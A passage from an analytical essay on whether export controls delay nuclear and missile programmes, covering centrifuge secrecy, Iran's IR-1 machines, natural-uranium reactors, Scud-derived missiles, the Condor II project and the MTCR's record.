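British experts came closest to his argument at the time, pointing out that important centrifuge research was already public and that a country could use it to build inefficient machines that would still produce HEU. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands nevertheless agreed in 1960 and 1961 to keep their newer work secret. John McCone, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, suspected that control might prove impossible but thought it "worth trying". The United States restricted access tightly. By late 1966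 only 495 people in the country had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for information on nuclear weapons. Secrecy could slow the spread of better designs, but the earlier research remained public.

Time's *Atoms at Retail* quotes Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, a member of the congressional committee on atomic energy, warning that centrifuges had put weapons-grade material within reach of "not just a few but of many nations". Decades later, in the mid-2010s, Acton counted only fourteen states that operated enrichment plants of any kind.

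Kemp explains the small number by arguing that most countries that could build weapons prefer good relations with the rest of the world, and that several with their own centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never went further. This is plausible, but it makes his broader claim about "nearly all states" hard to test, because many of those states never tried to build a centrifuge and there is no way to know whether they would have succeeded.

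### Counting the countries that managed alone

The histories of past programmes are firmer evidence. Kemp and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes in some twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Jenkins's summary, thirteen of twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and several others could have. Nextgov reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

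Both counts come to about two-thirds, but they measure different achievements, because a small team might rely on foreign drawings and a programme without foreign help might need hundreds of engineers. Some countries did start with very few people. Australia's centrifuge project began with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers during its first three years. A team without foreign help could also read published research, which saved it from repeating decades of failed experiments.

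Critics can object that most of the countries that managed alone are not the ones export controls are meant to stop. Acton reports that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea use centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco, and that Brazil and India may too. Iraq had help from German experts, and Libya bought from Khan. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, the summary of a presentation on these programmes, argues, contrary to Kemp, that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on buying abroad. Italy and Sweden, by contrast, were industrial countries, so their success shows little about what a poorer state could do under an embargo.

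One weakness of the objection is that accepting help does not prove a country needed it. An engineer who can buy a finished design will normally do so, even if he could have produced something similar in a few years. Better evidence that help was necessary would be a country with modest industry that wanted centrifuges, found no seller and failed to build them. Iraq's first centrifuge team, which never separated any uranium, looks like such a case. But it used an American design older than the machine in Kemp's argument, and it worked for only about a year before the Germans began helping.

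Brazil is a better test, though an imperfect one. In 1954 it tried to buy three centrifuges from a West German firm. The machines were so weak that they would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department judged the sale contrary to American interests, and the Allied occupation authorities rejected it. Brazil later developed its own centrifuges, at first with a team of perhaps ten to twenty people, and its president announced in September 1987 that it had enriched uranium. Brazil did not pursue centrifuges steadily in between, so the 33 years don't measure how long the refusal delayed it. Acton's suspicion about its technology also makes it doubtful that Brazil succeeded without outside help.

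Estimates of the cost differ just as widely. Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), says that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. Acton thinks that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale is likely to cost at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. Much of the gap arises because Kemp gives the price of a very small plant, while Acton also counts development work. José Goldemberg, Brazil's former secretary of state for science and technology, put the development cost of his country's programme at about $250 million as of 2005, which is in Acton's range. Even that is perhaps a quarter of what Iraq spent on its five enrichment methods, so money alone would not stop a moderately wealthy government.

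### Making up for low output with numbers

Engineers measure the work a centrifuge does in separative work units. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Urenco's early models each did one unit a year or less, and its best machines were approaching 100 by 2004. One of the best 2004 machines could therefore replace about a hundred early ones.

For the state with the old design, a hundredfold gap affects the date less than it affects the number of machines. In the earlier model of a factory that never stops building, machines four times worse only doubled the time. By the same rule, machines a hundred times worse take ten times as long to reach the same quantity. If the good machines need three months, the poor ones need two and a half years. A factory that makes ten times as many of the poor machines each month shortens this to about nine and a half months.

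These calculations are idealised, because more machines also mean more joints, breakdowns and staff, and the model leaves out set-up time. They still show why a simple centrifuge is a much better substitute than Iraq's separators were. Each separator needed so much iron that Iraq could not make up for poor output by building more. Centrifuges are small, use little power and suit mass production, so a state can realistically build thousands.

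Even a programme meant only to produce reactor fuel can afford the extra cost. The *Physics Today* article calculates that if a country paid three times the market price for enrichment, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 percent more. This agrees with Acton's figure that enrichment typically accounts for at most 5 percent of the cost of electricity. A government can justify the extra expense as a way to avoid depending on foreign fuel, so it is hard to argue that an inefficient plant must be meant for weapons.

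### Iran and the IR-1

Iran relied on a weak centrifuge for longer than any other country whose programme outsiders have followed closely. Its first-generation machine, the IR-1, is a version of Pakistan's first centrifuge, which in turn came from an early Urenco design. The *Physics Today* article gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Iran gets its first drawings and components from Khan's network |
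| 1999 and 2002 | It carries out a few tests with small amounts of uranium gas |
| August 2002 | Outsiders reveal the secret programme |
| November 2003 | Iran suspends enrichment during talks |
| June 2004 | It resumes making centrifuges |
| January 2006 | It resumes enrichment |
| April 2006 | It tests its first complete cascade, of 164 machines |

Nineteen years passed between the first foreign parts and the first complete cascade, and the suspension accounts for at most a little over two of them. The country took about seventeen years apart from the suspension, even though it had drawings of a working machine. Union Carbide had thought eight years would be enough for a non-industrial country with help.

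Kemp's critics can say that the basic centrifuge was plainly not easy if Iran took so long even with Khan's assistance, while Kemp can reply that the assistance cannot have been worth much. Burr writes that the network's first deliveries were apparently of low quality, that better designs followed in the late 1990s, and that experts dispute whether any of it gave Iran a meaningful head start. Poor parts may even have slowed Iran down, because its engineers had to work out whether their own mistakes or the purchased parts had caused a failure. The dates alone also don't show how hard Iran was trying, and a programme with a small budget and little urgency can be slow with any machine.

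Once the first cascade worked, the IR-1's low output held Iran back much less. Jenkins puts the total in 2014 at 19,000 centrifuges, so Iran had added an average of about 2,400 a year since April 2006. Only about half were operating, so the number installed overstates what the plants could do. Even so, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013. In terms of the earlier formula, most of Iran's delay came from setting up and comparatively little from production.

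Iran took much longer to install better machines in large numbers. It had drawings of a more advanced centrifuge by the end of the 1990s. In May 2025, according to Iran Watch, its main plant at Natanz was running 46 cascades of more powerful centrifuges but still had 36 cascades of IR-1s, and Iran was operating six more IR-1 cascades elsewhere. Several factors besides export controls help explain why Iran was still using a poor machine after almost four decades.

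Sabotage explains little of why Iran was slow to replace its IR-1 centrifuges with better machines. Stuxnet attacked the IR-1s, which if anything gave Iran another reason to replace them.

Agreed limits explain much of Iran's reliance on IR-1 centrifuges in the later period. The 2015 nuclear agreement reduced the number of operating centrifuges and allowed Iran to produce enriched uranium only with IR-1s. Iran accepted these limits in return for relief from sanctions, so its use of IR-1s in those years is not evidence of whether it could have built better machines. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

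Supplier denial mattered most before 2015. The advanced machines used carbon fibre, and Iran's attempts to buy it abroad often failed. The agreement cannot explain the delay of fifteen years or more between the arrival of the better drawings and 2015, and the suspension explains only a small part of it. The rest must be due to some mixture of scarce materials, a more difficult machine and Iran's own priorities. Nobody can tell from the dates alone how much each contributed, but the pattern fits Kemp's concession that controls do hold back the better centrifuges.

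The old IR-1's contribution by 2025 depends on how much better the newer machines were. IR-1s made up 44 percent of the cascades at the main plant. As an illustration, if the cascades were of similar size and each newer one did twice the work of an IR-1 cascade, the IR-1s would have supplied 28 percent of the plant's output. If each newer cascade did four times the work, the IR-1s would have supplied 16 percent.

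The IR-1 had mattered more before the newer machines came into use. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) reports that September 2025 was the first time in over 15 years that Iran had no identifiable route to weapon-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants. This implies that Iran had such a route by about 2010, when its production plants used IR-1s. Large numbers of a weak machine had been enough to give Iran the option of making weapon-grade uranium, whether or not it intended to.

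### After the attacks of 2025

Israel and the United States closed the route by bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The institute concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all the installed centrifuges, almost 22,000, at three enrichment sites, and had destroyed Iran's ability to make centrifuges and the uranium gas they process.

The institute was less certain about what survived elsewhere. It stopped publishing an estimate of how quickly Iran could make weapon-grade uranium, because any estimate would require guessing how many centrifuges Iran had built but not installed, and how much enriched uranium it could still reach. The IAEA reported on 3 September 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium, meaning that it could no longer account for the material from one inspection to the next. It had lost track of Iran's production and stock of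 centrifuges and rotors earlier, and said it would not be able to restore that record. Iran had also planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the institute places in a tunnel complex there. The American attacks destroyed the complex's three entrances. Iran had since regained access to at least one of them, though the plant did not look ready to operate.

Kemp's argument implies that a country in this position could build basic centrifuges again, because its engineers would still know how. But bombing destroys factories and kills trained people, and it makes it dangerous to assemble the thousands of machines that a weak design needs. A state that expects another attack therefore has more reason to want a few good centrifuges in a small building, but suppliers can control the materials for those. How much this affects Iran depends largely on the parts and machines that inspectors can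 no longer count.

### Reactors that need no enriched fuel

The corresponding simplification on the plutonium route is to use a reactor that runs on natural uranium. Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, but the water also absorbs some of them, so the fuel has to contain more uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Heavy water and very pure graphite absorb far fewer neutrons, so a reactor that uses either can run on natural uranium. The first reactors of the 1940s ran on natural uranium because nobody yet had enriched uranium in quantity.

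Natural-uranium reactors appeal to a state that expects suppliers to refuse because it can make the fuel without enriching uranium. The Karachi reactor ran on natural uranium, so when Canada cut off its fuel, Pakistan could build its own fuel plant. If the reactor had needed enriched uranium, Pakistan would have had to find another seller or wait for its enrichment plant at Kahuta, which was then only beginning.

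France may have sold Iraq the Osirak reactor instead of the natural-uranium reactor Iraq had asked for partly because Osirak used highly enriched uranium fuel, which left Iraq dependent on the seller for each new load.

A state that uses natural uranium can get fuel more easily, but it then needs heavy water or graphite, both of which have been on the trigger list since 1974. Iraq's design for a heavy-water reactor, Project 182, lapsed partly because Iraq had no heavy water. Graphite of the next grade down worked well enough in Iraq's separators but would have been much less suitable for a reactor, where graphite is chosen for its purity. Natural-uranium reactors also get less energy from each tonne of fuel, so they produce more used fuel to handle and reprocess.

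### Plutonium from ordinary power reactors

A state with a power reactor might take plutonium from its used fuel instead of building a special reactor, but that plutonium is of a lower grade. The former US congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) defined reactor-grade plutonium as containing at least 20 percent of two unwanted isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. Weapon-grade plutonium typically contains 6 percent or less. Reactor-grade plutonium has more of these isotopes because power companies leave fuel in the reactor for a year or more to get the most energy out of it.

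Acton writes that experts have debated at length whether plutonium from modern power reactors is suitable for weapons. They disagree mainly about how reliable and predictable such weapons would be. Those who doubt the material's value can point out that a government spending heavily on a weapon will want to be sure it works and will look for better material. Those who worry about its use answer that a government without better material might accept some uncertainty, since a weapon that only probably works can still frighten an enemy.

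The IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons, which is sensible for inspectors because missing a diversion would be much worse than guarding some material too carefully. A state with a choice might still prefer a higher grade. In 1978 the CIA explained the size of the Chashma plant by assuming that operators would run the Karachi reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium, which suggests that its analysts considered the better grade worth some trouble.

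The dispute also matters for judging how much the French refusal achieved. Spector's estimate of three or four weapons' worth of plutonium a year depends on Pakistan being able to use what Karachi made in normal operation. If it could, Chashma would have given Pakistan a steady supply while the reactor generated electricity as usual. If not, Pakistan would have had to change how it ran its only power reactor, losing some electricity and doing so while inspectors counted the fuel.

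## Older missile designs

A state with enough plutonium or uranium for a nuclear weapon still needs a way to deliver the weapon. Most governments that wanted a bomb also wanted a ballistic missile, which burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts to the target. Those that could not buy a modern missile usually started from the Soviet Scud.

The Scud was old, simple and easy to find. Bowen (1997) writes in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that the Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s and sold the Scud-B, with a range of 280 kilometres, to several Arab states. About a dozen countries had Scuds by 1987, when seven industrial countries announced the MTCR. Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that the negotiators had already given up on stopping the Scud from spreading further and drafted the rules to avoid the problem.

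North Korea also exported Scuds to Iran and Syria. In 1996 it supplied Scud technology and spare parts to Egypt, which many analysts believe had provided North Korea's first Scud technology around 1980. Also in 1996, someone in Russia illegally shipped eight launchers and at least 24 missiles to Armenia.

### What an older missile gives up

Range is the distance a missile can fly, and payload is the weight it can carry, mostly the warhead. A missile flies farther with a lighter payload. The MTCR applies its strictest rules to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Bowen explains that 500 kilograms was the least officials thought a simple nuclear warhead would weigh, and that 300 kilometres matched the distances between enemies in the smallest regions of concern, mainly the Middle East.

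A missile can fly farther with a lighter warhead, which made this threshold easy to dispute. China advertised a range of 280 kilometres for its M-11 missile, just under the limit. The United States replied that with a smaller warhead the missile would fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry over 500 kilograms. In 1994 China accepted the American rule, which is based on what a missile could do rather than the range its maker claims.

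Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half the missiles land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the share landing within any other distance R is:

share within R = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

Missiles are usually less accurate at longer ranges, because a small error in speed or direction when the engine stops causes a larger miss. Suppose a missile has a CEP of 1 kilometre at the Scud-B's range of 280 kilometres, and engineers extend its range to 650 kilometres without improving its guidance. If the miss distance grows in proportion to range, the CEP becomes 2.3 kilometres. The share of missiles landing within 1 kilometre of an airfield falls from 50 percent to 12 percent, so the attacker needs about four times as many for the same number of hits. Almost all of them would still land within 8 kilometres of the centre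 of a large city.

A missile's preparation time depends largely on its fuel. Crews normally load the Scud's liquid fuel shortly before launch, and preparing the missile can take about an hour in the open. A solid-fuel missile already has its propellant inside as a rubbery block, so the crew can fire within minutes and needs fewer vehicles. But large blocks of solid propellant are difficult to make without flaws, and the machinery for mixing and casting the propellant is specialised enough that suppliers can control its sale.

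### The Condor II

The best-documented attempt to buy a modern solid-fuel missile is the Condor II. The project began in Argentina, which hired a West German firm in 1979 to develop a smaller missile that would carry 400 kilograms for 150 kilometres. During the 1982 Falklands War, France stopped arms deliveries, which left Argentina with only five Exocet anti-ship missiles. After Argentina lost the war, its air force wanted to be able to hit the islands from the mainland. According to NTI, the Condor II was to carry 500 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres.

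Egypt and Iraq joined because they wanted a missile that could reach Israel. Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, a share of more than $3 billion, while Egypt was to use its good relations with Washington. About twenty West European firms and more than 150 of their engineers worked on the project. Bowen reports that American intelligence revealed in July 1988 that Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles.

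Published figures for the missile differ. The report of an American inquiry into Iraq's weapons, published after the 2003 invasion (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004), gives a range of up to 750 kilometres for Iraq's version. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Badr-2000* gives about 1,000 kilometres and a payload of "supposedly" 350 kilograms. According to that page, Argentina planned a liquid-fuel second stage, whereas Iraq wanted solid fuel in both stages.

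The MTCR did not stop the project at once. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that firms in several member states were still supplying Argentina, as were companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. A criminal case may have hurt the project more. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials. The historian Owen Sirrs, cited by NTI, thinks the indictments essentially broke up the supply network. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989.

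Iraq left the same year. The United States was also pressing Argentina directly, and in September 1989 American officials warned President Carlos Menem in Washington that his country could lose American credits. By November 1990 he had officially ended the programme, according to a CIA report cited by FAS, although the air force fought to keep control of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina handed over the last missing parts only in September 1993, and that its defence minister asked for access to sensitive American technology in return.

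Bowen attributes Argentina's decision to stop largely to the embargo and American pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, a sceptical history of the MTCR, gives at least as much weight to political change in Argentina and better relations with its neighbours. It also points to the roughly $2 billion in American aid that Egypt received each year. Argentina had financial reasons to stop too. Inflation had reached 40 percent a month, and one estimate put the cost of finishing alone at $6.6 billion or more.

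The missile was also far from ready. Argentina had built five prototypes by 1990, but a 1988 test with a dummy had revealed serious problems, the guidance system still did not work properly, and no real flight test took place. Even with willing suppliers, the partners would probably have waited several more years. According to the American inquiry, Iraq cancelled because deliveries had fallen far behind schedule. The embargo or ordinary trouble with a difficult design could have caused the delays.

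Of the three partners, Argentina then gave up long-range missiles, joined the MTCR in 1993 and gained access to American computers and nuclear technology. Egypt went back to the Scud with North Korean help. Iraq kept the Condor II designs and two large propellant mixers, but for the time being it relied on the Scuds it had already modified.

### Iraq's longer-range Scuds

Iraq bought 819 Scud-Bs from the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1988. They were of limited use in its war with Iran because Tehran was too far from the border for them to reach, while Iranian Scuds could hit Baghdad. In 1987 Iraqi engineers produced the Al-Hussein, a modified Scud with a range of 650 kilometres. Its warhead weighed roughly half as much as the Scud-B's, which was about a tonne.

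At first Iraq used up three Scuds for every Al-Hussein. Its engineers soon learned to make each Al-Hussein from a single Scud, and even recovered some of the missiles they had taken apart. Iraq had hundreds of Scuds in store, so it could absorb the early losses.

Iraq worked on Scud-based missiles and the Condor II at the same time, much as Pakistan pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium, so it did not simply fall back on the Scud after losing the Condor II. It had the Al-Hussein, a modified Scud, two years before it left the Condor project, and fired it at Iranian cities in 1988, when the Condor II had yet to fly. The older design was also quicker for Iraq, which already had Scuds and knew how to launch them.

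The Al-Hussein was good enough for attacks on cities. The Special Advisor to the DCI judges that Iraq's response to the Iranian bombardment of Baghdad "probably saved Saddam". In 1991 Iraq fired the missile at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Many broke apart on the way down because they flew faster and farther than the Scud was designed to fly. Saddam still boasted of the thirty-nine missiles fired at Israel and asked who would fire the fortieth.

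Whether the Al-Hussein met Iraq's original goal therefore depends on the target. It could frighten people in Tehran or Tel Aviv, but Iraq could not count on it to hit an air base.

The slow launch preparation seems to have been less of a handicap for Iraq than the textbook comparison suggests. After weeks of bombing in 1991, UN inspectors still found 48 Al-Husseins and eight launchers to destroy. Six of those launchers were of the Soviet type, and Iraq had bought only eleven of these.

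Iraq had much less success when it tried to develop the Scud further. The Al-Abbas was meant to fly 950 kilometres and reached about 850 in a 1988 test, but it had many problems and Iraq did not fly it after 1990. In December 1989 Iraq launched the Al-Abid, a space rocket with five Scud-type missiles strapped together as its first stage. It left the pad but then collapsed between two of its stages.

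Iraq also tried to make solid-fuel missiles itself. After 1991 the UN allowed it missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and it developed a small solid-fuel one, the Al-Fat'h. Iraq could not buy or make a suitable guidance system, so the army began to receive the missile without one in late 2001. Around 2000 the head of military industry ordered a solid-fuel missile with a range of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. His engineers tried to make a prototype motor from a barrel section of the "supergun", an abandoned giant cannon, but could not weld the metals together. They also repaired one of the mixers left over from the Condor II.

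Iraq still had no long-range solid-fuel missile when the United States invaded in 2003, fourteen years after Iraq left the Condor project. Two wars, UN inspections and sanctions took up most of that period, so the missile suppliers' refusal to provide technology can explain only part of the delay. In 2000 Iraq also discussed buying a 1,300-kilometre-range missile from North Korea, probably the Nodong, another descendant of the Scud.

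### A warhead too heavy for the missile

A missile that can't carry much weight can also delay a nuclear weapon. Albright reports that Iraq's first weapon concept, in mid-1988, was too heavy for any Iraqi missile, and that officials then told the designers to reduce its weight to about a tonne or less. A tonne was still roughly twice the Al-Hussein's payload.

Iraq could have made a smaller warhead for the Al-Hussein, but inspectors judged that this would take significantly longer than finishing a basic explosive device. Iraq could instead wait for a larger missile, based on the Al-Abid, that was meant to carry a tonne for 1,200 kilometres. It did not expect that missile before 1993, and even that date was optimistic after the Al-Abid's only flight failed.

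A missile ready in 1993 would still have come before the uranium from Iraq's own enrichment plants, but too late for the crash programme of August 1990. If that programme had produced a device by the end of 1991, Iraq would have had to wait at least another year for a missile to carry it, so the missile rather than the uranium would have determined when Iraq had a deliverable weapon.

A one-tonne warhead would also have been too heavy for the Condor II, whose planned payload of 350 to 500 kilograms was no larger than the Al-Hussein's. Without the Condor II, Iraq lost range, accuracy and quick launching, but little or no payload capacity.

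### The Nodong and its buyers

North Korea developed the Scud family furthest. It tested the Nodong, a larger liquid-fuel missile, in 1993, and supplied it to Pakistan and Iran. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) cites unnamed officials who said Pakistan received plans as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998, and Iran tested its version, the Shahab-3, a few months later.

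| Missile | Range | First test or use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B | 280 km | 1960s | sold widely |
| Al-Hussein | 650 km | 1987 | used in 1988 and 1991 |
| Al-Abbas | 950 km planned, about 850 km reached | 1988 | not flown after 1990 |
| Nodong | 1,000 to 1,300 km | 1993 | supplied to Pakistan and Iran |
| Condor II | 750 to 1,000 km planned | never flown | dismantled by 1993 |

Within about four years of the Condor II project's collapse, missiles based on older technology had exceeded the Condor II's range. Pakistan and Iran had such missiles by 1998, eleven years after the MTCR began. They used liquid fuel and, like the older design they came from, were slow to prepare and inaccurate.

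It is less clear how much of the Nodong was North Korea's own work. For many years most analysts believed that North Korea had developed it largely alone from Scud technology. Then in October 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, apparently based on a Soviet submarine missile. Karp describes a later analysis that concluded North Korea had also depended on Russian supplies and technology for the Scuds and Nodongs it exported. If that is right, the Nodong is much weaker evidence of what an isolated country can do with an old design.

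There is a similar dispute about Iran. Ellis lists several incidents from the late 1990s. In 1997 the Russian security service reportedly cancelled a Russian organisation's contract with Iran for work on missile motors. A year later, customs officers in Azerbaijan seized 22 tons of special steel, allegedly Russian, on its way to Iran. Russian officials denied transferring missile technology. The one senior minister who admitted that some of the American information was true was later censured for it.

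American diplomatic cables also contain allegations that Chinese-made graphite parts for rockets were still reaching Iran through North Korea as of 2010. The missile specialist Uzi Rubin nevertheless argues that Iran's industry had grown too strong for export controls to stop, and that imports only sped it up. Both claims could be true, since a country may be able to make a part and still prefer to buy it. Chatelus thinks North Korea and Pakistan have gone a long way towards independence but still face bottlenecks that suppliers can exploit.

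Pakistan and Iran substituted an older type of missile for a modern one when they each bought a version of the Nodong. This was also an ordinary purchase from a government that ignored the MTCR. Some deliveries also involved evasion. In June 1999, Indian customs officers searched a North Korean ship, probably bound for Pakistan, and found Scud blueprints and missile components in crates labelled as water purification machinery. Bowen thinks sanctions had little effect on North Korea because it was already under a comprehensive embargo and needed the income.

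### The move to solid fuel

Both countries later developed large solid-fuel missiles, the kind the Condor partners had wanted. Iran first tested one, the two-stage Sejjil, in 2008, ten years after the Shahab-3. North Korea tested the Pukguksong-2, which is fired from a vehicle on land, in 2017, twenty-four years after the Nodong.

These intervals overstate what export controls achieved. No supplier cancelled a contract to sell either country a solid-fuel missile, and no Western firm would have sold one to North Korea with or without the MTCR. Both countries had a working liquid-fuel missile in the meantime, so replacing it was less urgent. The Condor II gives some idea of how long development takes under better conditions. With money from Iraq and engineers from much of Western Europe, the partners had only untested prototypes about seven years after signing the first contracts.

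Iran also kept using liquid fuel. In September 2017 it paraded a new liquid-fuel missile, the Khorramshahr. It was probably derived from the North Korean Musudan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

### India's cryogenic engine

India's civil space programme was refused cryogenic engine technology, which no older design could adequately replace. A cryogenic engine burns hydrogen and oxygen that have been cooled into liquids. It gets more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines do, so a rocket with one in its upper stage can lift a heavier satellite. Such cold liquids are inconvenient in a missile that must be kept ready for launch, but the MTCR also covers space rockets because they share most of their technology with missiles.

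In November 1990 the Soviet space agency agreed to sell India cryogenic engines and the technology to make them. The United States considered the sale a violation of the MTCR guidelines, which Moscow had promised five months earlier to follow. The United States had also persuaded France not to sell India rocket engine technology. It sanctioned the Russian and Indian organisations involved, and made changing the deal a condition of Russia's entry into the satellite launch market and its part in the international space station. In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology.

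India could fly the Russian engines but could not make more of them. Using an upper stage with ordinary fuel would have meant settling for lighter satellites, and paying a foreign company to launch the heavy ones would have left India dependent on outsiders. Its engineers had to develop the engine technology they had been denied, and they did not successfully fly a home-built stage until the 21st century.

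Only part of that period counts as calendar delay, because India would have needed some years to learn to make the engine even with full Russian cooperation. Bowen also mentions reports that transfers continued in 1993 after Russia had promised to stop them, and that 60 to 80 percent of them were completed. If the reports are accurate, India was slow despite having received most of what it had paid for. Either the transfers that were never completed covered the hardest steps, or the drawings and equipment were of limited use without Russian engineers to explain them.

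### What the MTCR did to missile programmes

Fewer countries now work on long-range missiles than when the MTCR began. Karp writes that about a dozen were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and in 2012 he counted four: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Knox (2017) compiled data on all ballistic missiles that states held in May 2017 and concluded that the MTCR had slowed their spread. In a favourable account, the Arms Control Association says the regime helped to suppress the spread "to a remarkable degree".

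Counts of this kind cannot separate the effect of the MTCR from that of other changes after 1987. The Cold War ended, wars between states became rarer, and elected governments replaced several military ones. Karp, who thinks well of the MTCR, observes that some countries that gave up missiles kept building space rockets, so they still had the ability to build missiles. He mostly credits a growing expectation that governments should not spread missiles.

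A history from the Arms Control Association calls the success of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "minimal at best". It argues that the MTCR did not significantly slow India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and may even have helped their programmes by reviving political support at home. India officially justified its missile work partly as protection against embargoes. Pikayev (2001) took the North Korean and Iranian launches of 1998 as dramatic proof that the controls were inadequate. Mistry is less critical in *Beyond the MTCR*, and thinks controls can weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles.

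Evidence from individual programmes supports a moderate view. The embargo nearly halted work on Brazil's satellite launcher, even though Brazil reportedly got some guidance technology on the black market. India started early and obtained Western technology before the controls existed, but Bowen thinks its missiles would have been much further along without the controls. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Too late for missile nonproliferation?* argues that export controls work best against longer-range missiles, which are harder to build and need repeated flight tests. Iraq's experience is consistent with this, since its engineers extended the Scud's range to 650 kilometres within a year or so but never made it reliable at 850.

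The decision not to restrict the Scud left the most damaging gap in the regime. Closing it in 1987 would have required the cooperation of the Soviet Union, which earned money and influence from its missile sales and had no part in the negotiations. By the time Moscow promised in June 1990 to follow the guidelines, Iraq had received all 819 of its missiles and North Korea was making Scuds for export.

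## Does substitution defeat denial?

Critics of export controls often say that refusing to sell a technology only makes the buyer pay more. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Another route to the same goal exists.
2. Suppliers do not control the things that route needs.
3. The buyer can make up for the route's inefficiency by building more.
4. The substitute reaches the goal no later than the denied item would have.

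If all four claims are true, the refusal makes the buyer's program less efficient but does not delay it. The claim about timing matters most, because a buyer that finishes on time has lost only money. The claims about routes, inputs and scale are mainly reasons to expect the buyer to finish on time.

Whether a late substitute defeats denial depends on what the suppliers hoped to achieve. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), accepted that controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons, but thought they could make programmes costlier and harder, and so give other policies time to work. By that standard, a buyer who gets the bomb ten years late has not defeated the controls, though someone who expected them to prevent the bomb altogether would say they had failed. Kemp and the defenders of controls therefore disagree less than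 they seem to, since he grants that controls cause delay.

### Other routes, and the help they need

A state denied one route to fissile material nearly always has another in principle. Physicists have known several routes since the 1940s, and Kemp's centrifuge histories suggest that many states could build at least a crude centrifuge. It is less clear that a state can take such a route alone, because most states that built a bomb had outside help.

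Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, lists six ways to get the means for a weapon: building them at home, working with other countries, buying, smuggling, capturing an enemy's facilities, and drawing on international organisations. Every state that succeeded used more than one. By her account, trade contributed to varying degrees to eight of the ten successful programmes, all but the American and British ones.

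Gheorghe explains the spread of weapons by competition among sellers. When several suppliers want the same order, the buyer can play them off against one another and get a better price, a better product and looser conditions of use. She illustrates this with the formula for the number of different groups of r suppliers that a buyer can pick from n:

C(n, r) = n! ÷ (r! × (n − r)!)

A buyer who sets four suppliers against each other at a time has 210 possible groups if there are ten suppliers, but only five if there are five. This count exaggerates the buyer's advantage, since the buyer needs only one willing seller, but it shows how much bargaining power a buyer loses when suppliers leave the market or act together.

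The great powers can restrain this competition if they are not too busy with their own rivalry. Gheorghe predicts more new nuclear states in the early Cold War than later, and her counts fit:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear states | New states per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | bitter rivalry between two | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–90 | two, on better terms | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | the United States alone | 1 | 0.4 |

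Ten cases can't settle the question, because much else changed over those seventy years, including the kind of state that wanted a bomb. Gheorghe therefore also traces the American and Soviet efforts in the histories of India, South Korea and Romania. If she is right, a buyer facing united suppliers has to rely more on its own industry. That protects it from outside interference, but she notes that it is costly and may not be the most efficient way to get a weapon.

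Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) studies what he calls sensitive assistance, which includes weapon designs, bomb material and help with enrichment or reprocessing. States that want a bomb rarely build their programmes alone, according to *Parsing Hype* (2010), the Carnegie Endowment's account of an event at which Kroenig spoke. The Carnegie Endowment says that China, worried about Indian power, gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. A. Q. Khan's disputed letter contains a similar claim. If the Carnegie account is accurate, Pakistan got round the French refusal partly by finding a more generous supplier.

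Matthew Fuhrmann extended the worry to civilian help in *Atomic Assistance* (2012), arguing that "Atoms for Peace" programmes cause nuclear insecurity. Koch's findings in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2014) are consistent with this. A nuclear rival and earlier experience with reactors had the largest effects on whether a country started a weapons programme. Koch used event-history models, which estimate how different conditions change the chance that a government takes a decision in a given year, and included every country from 1939.

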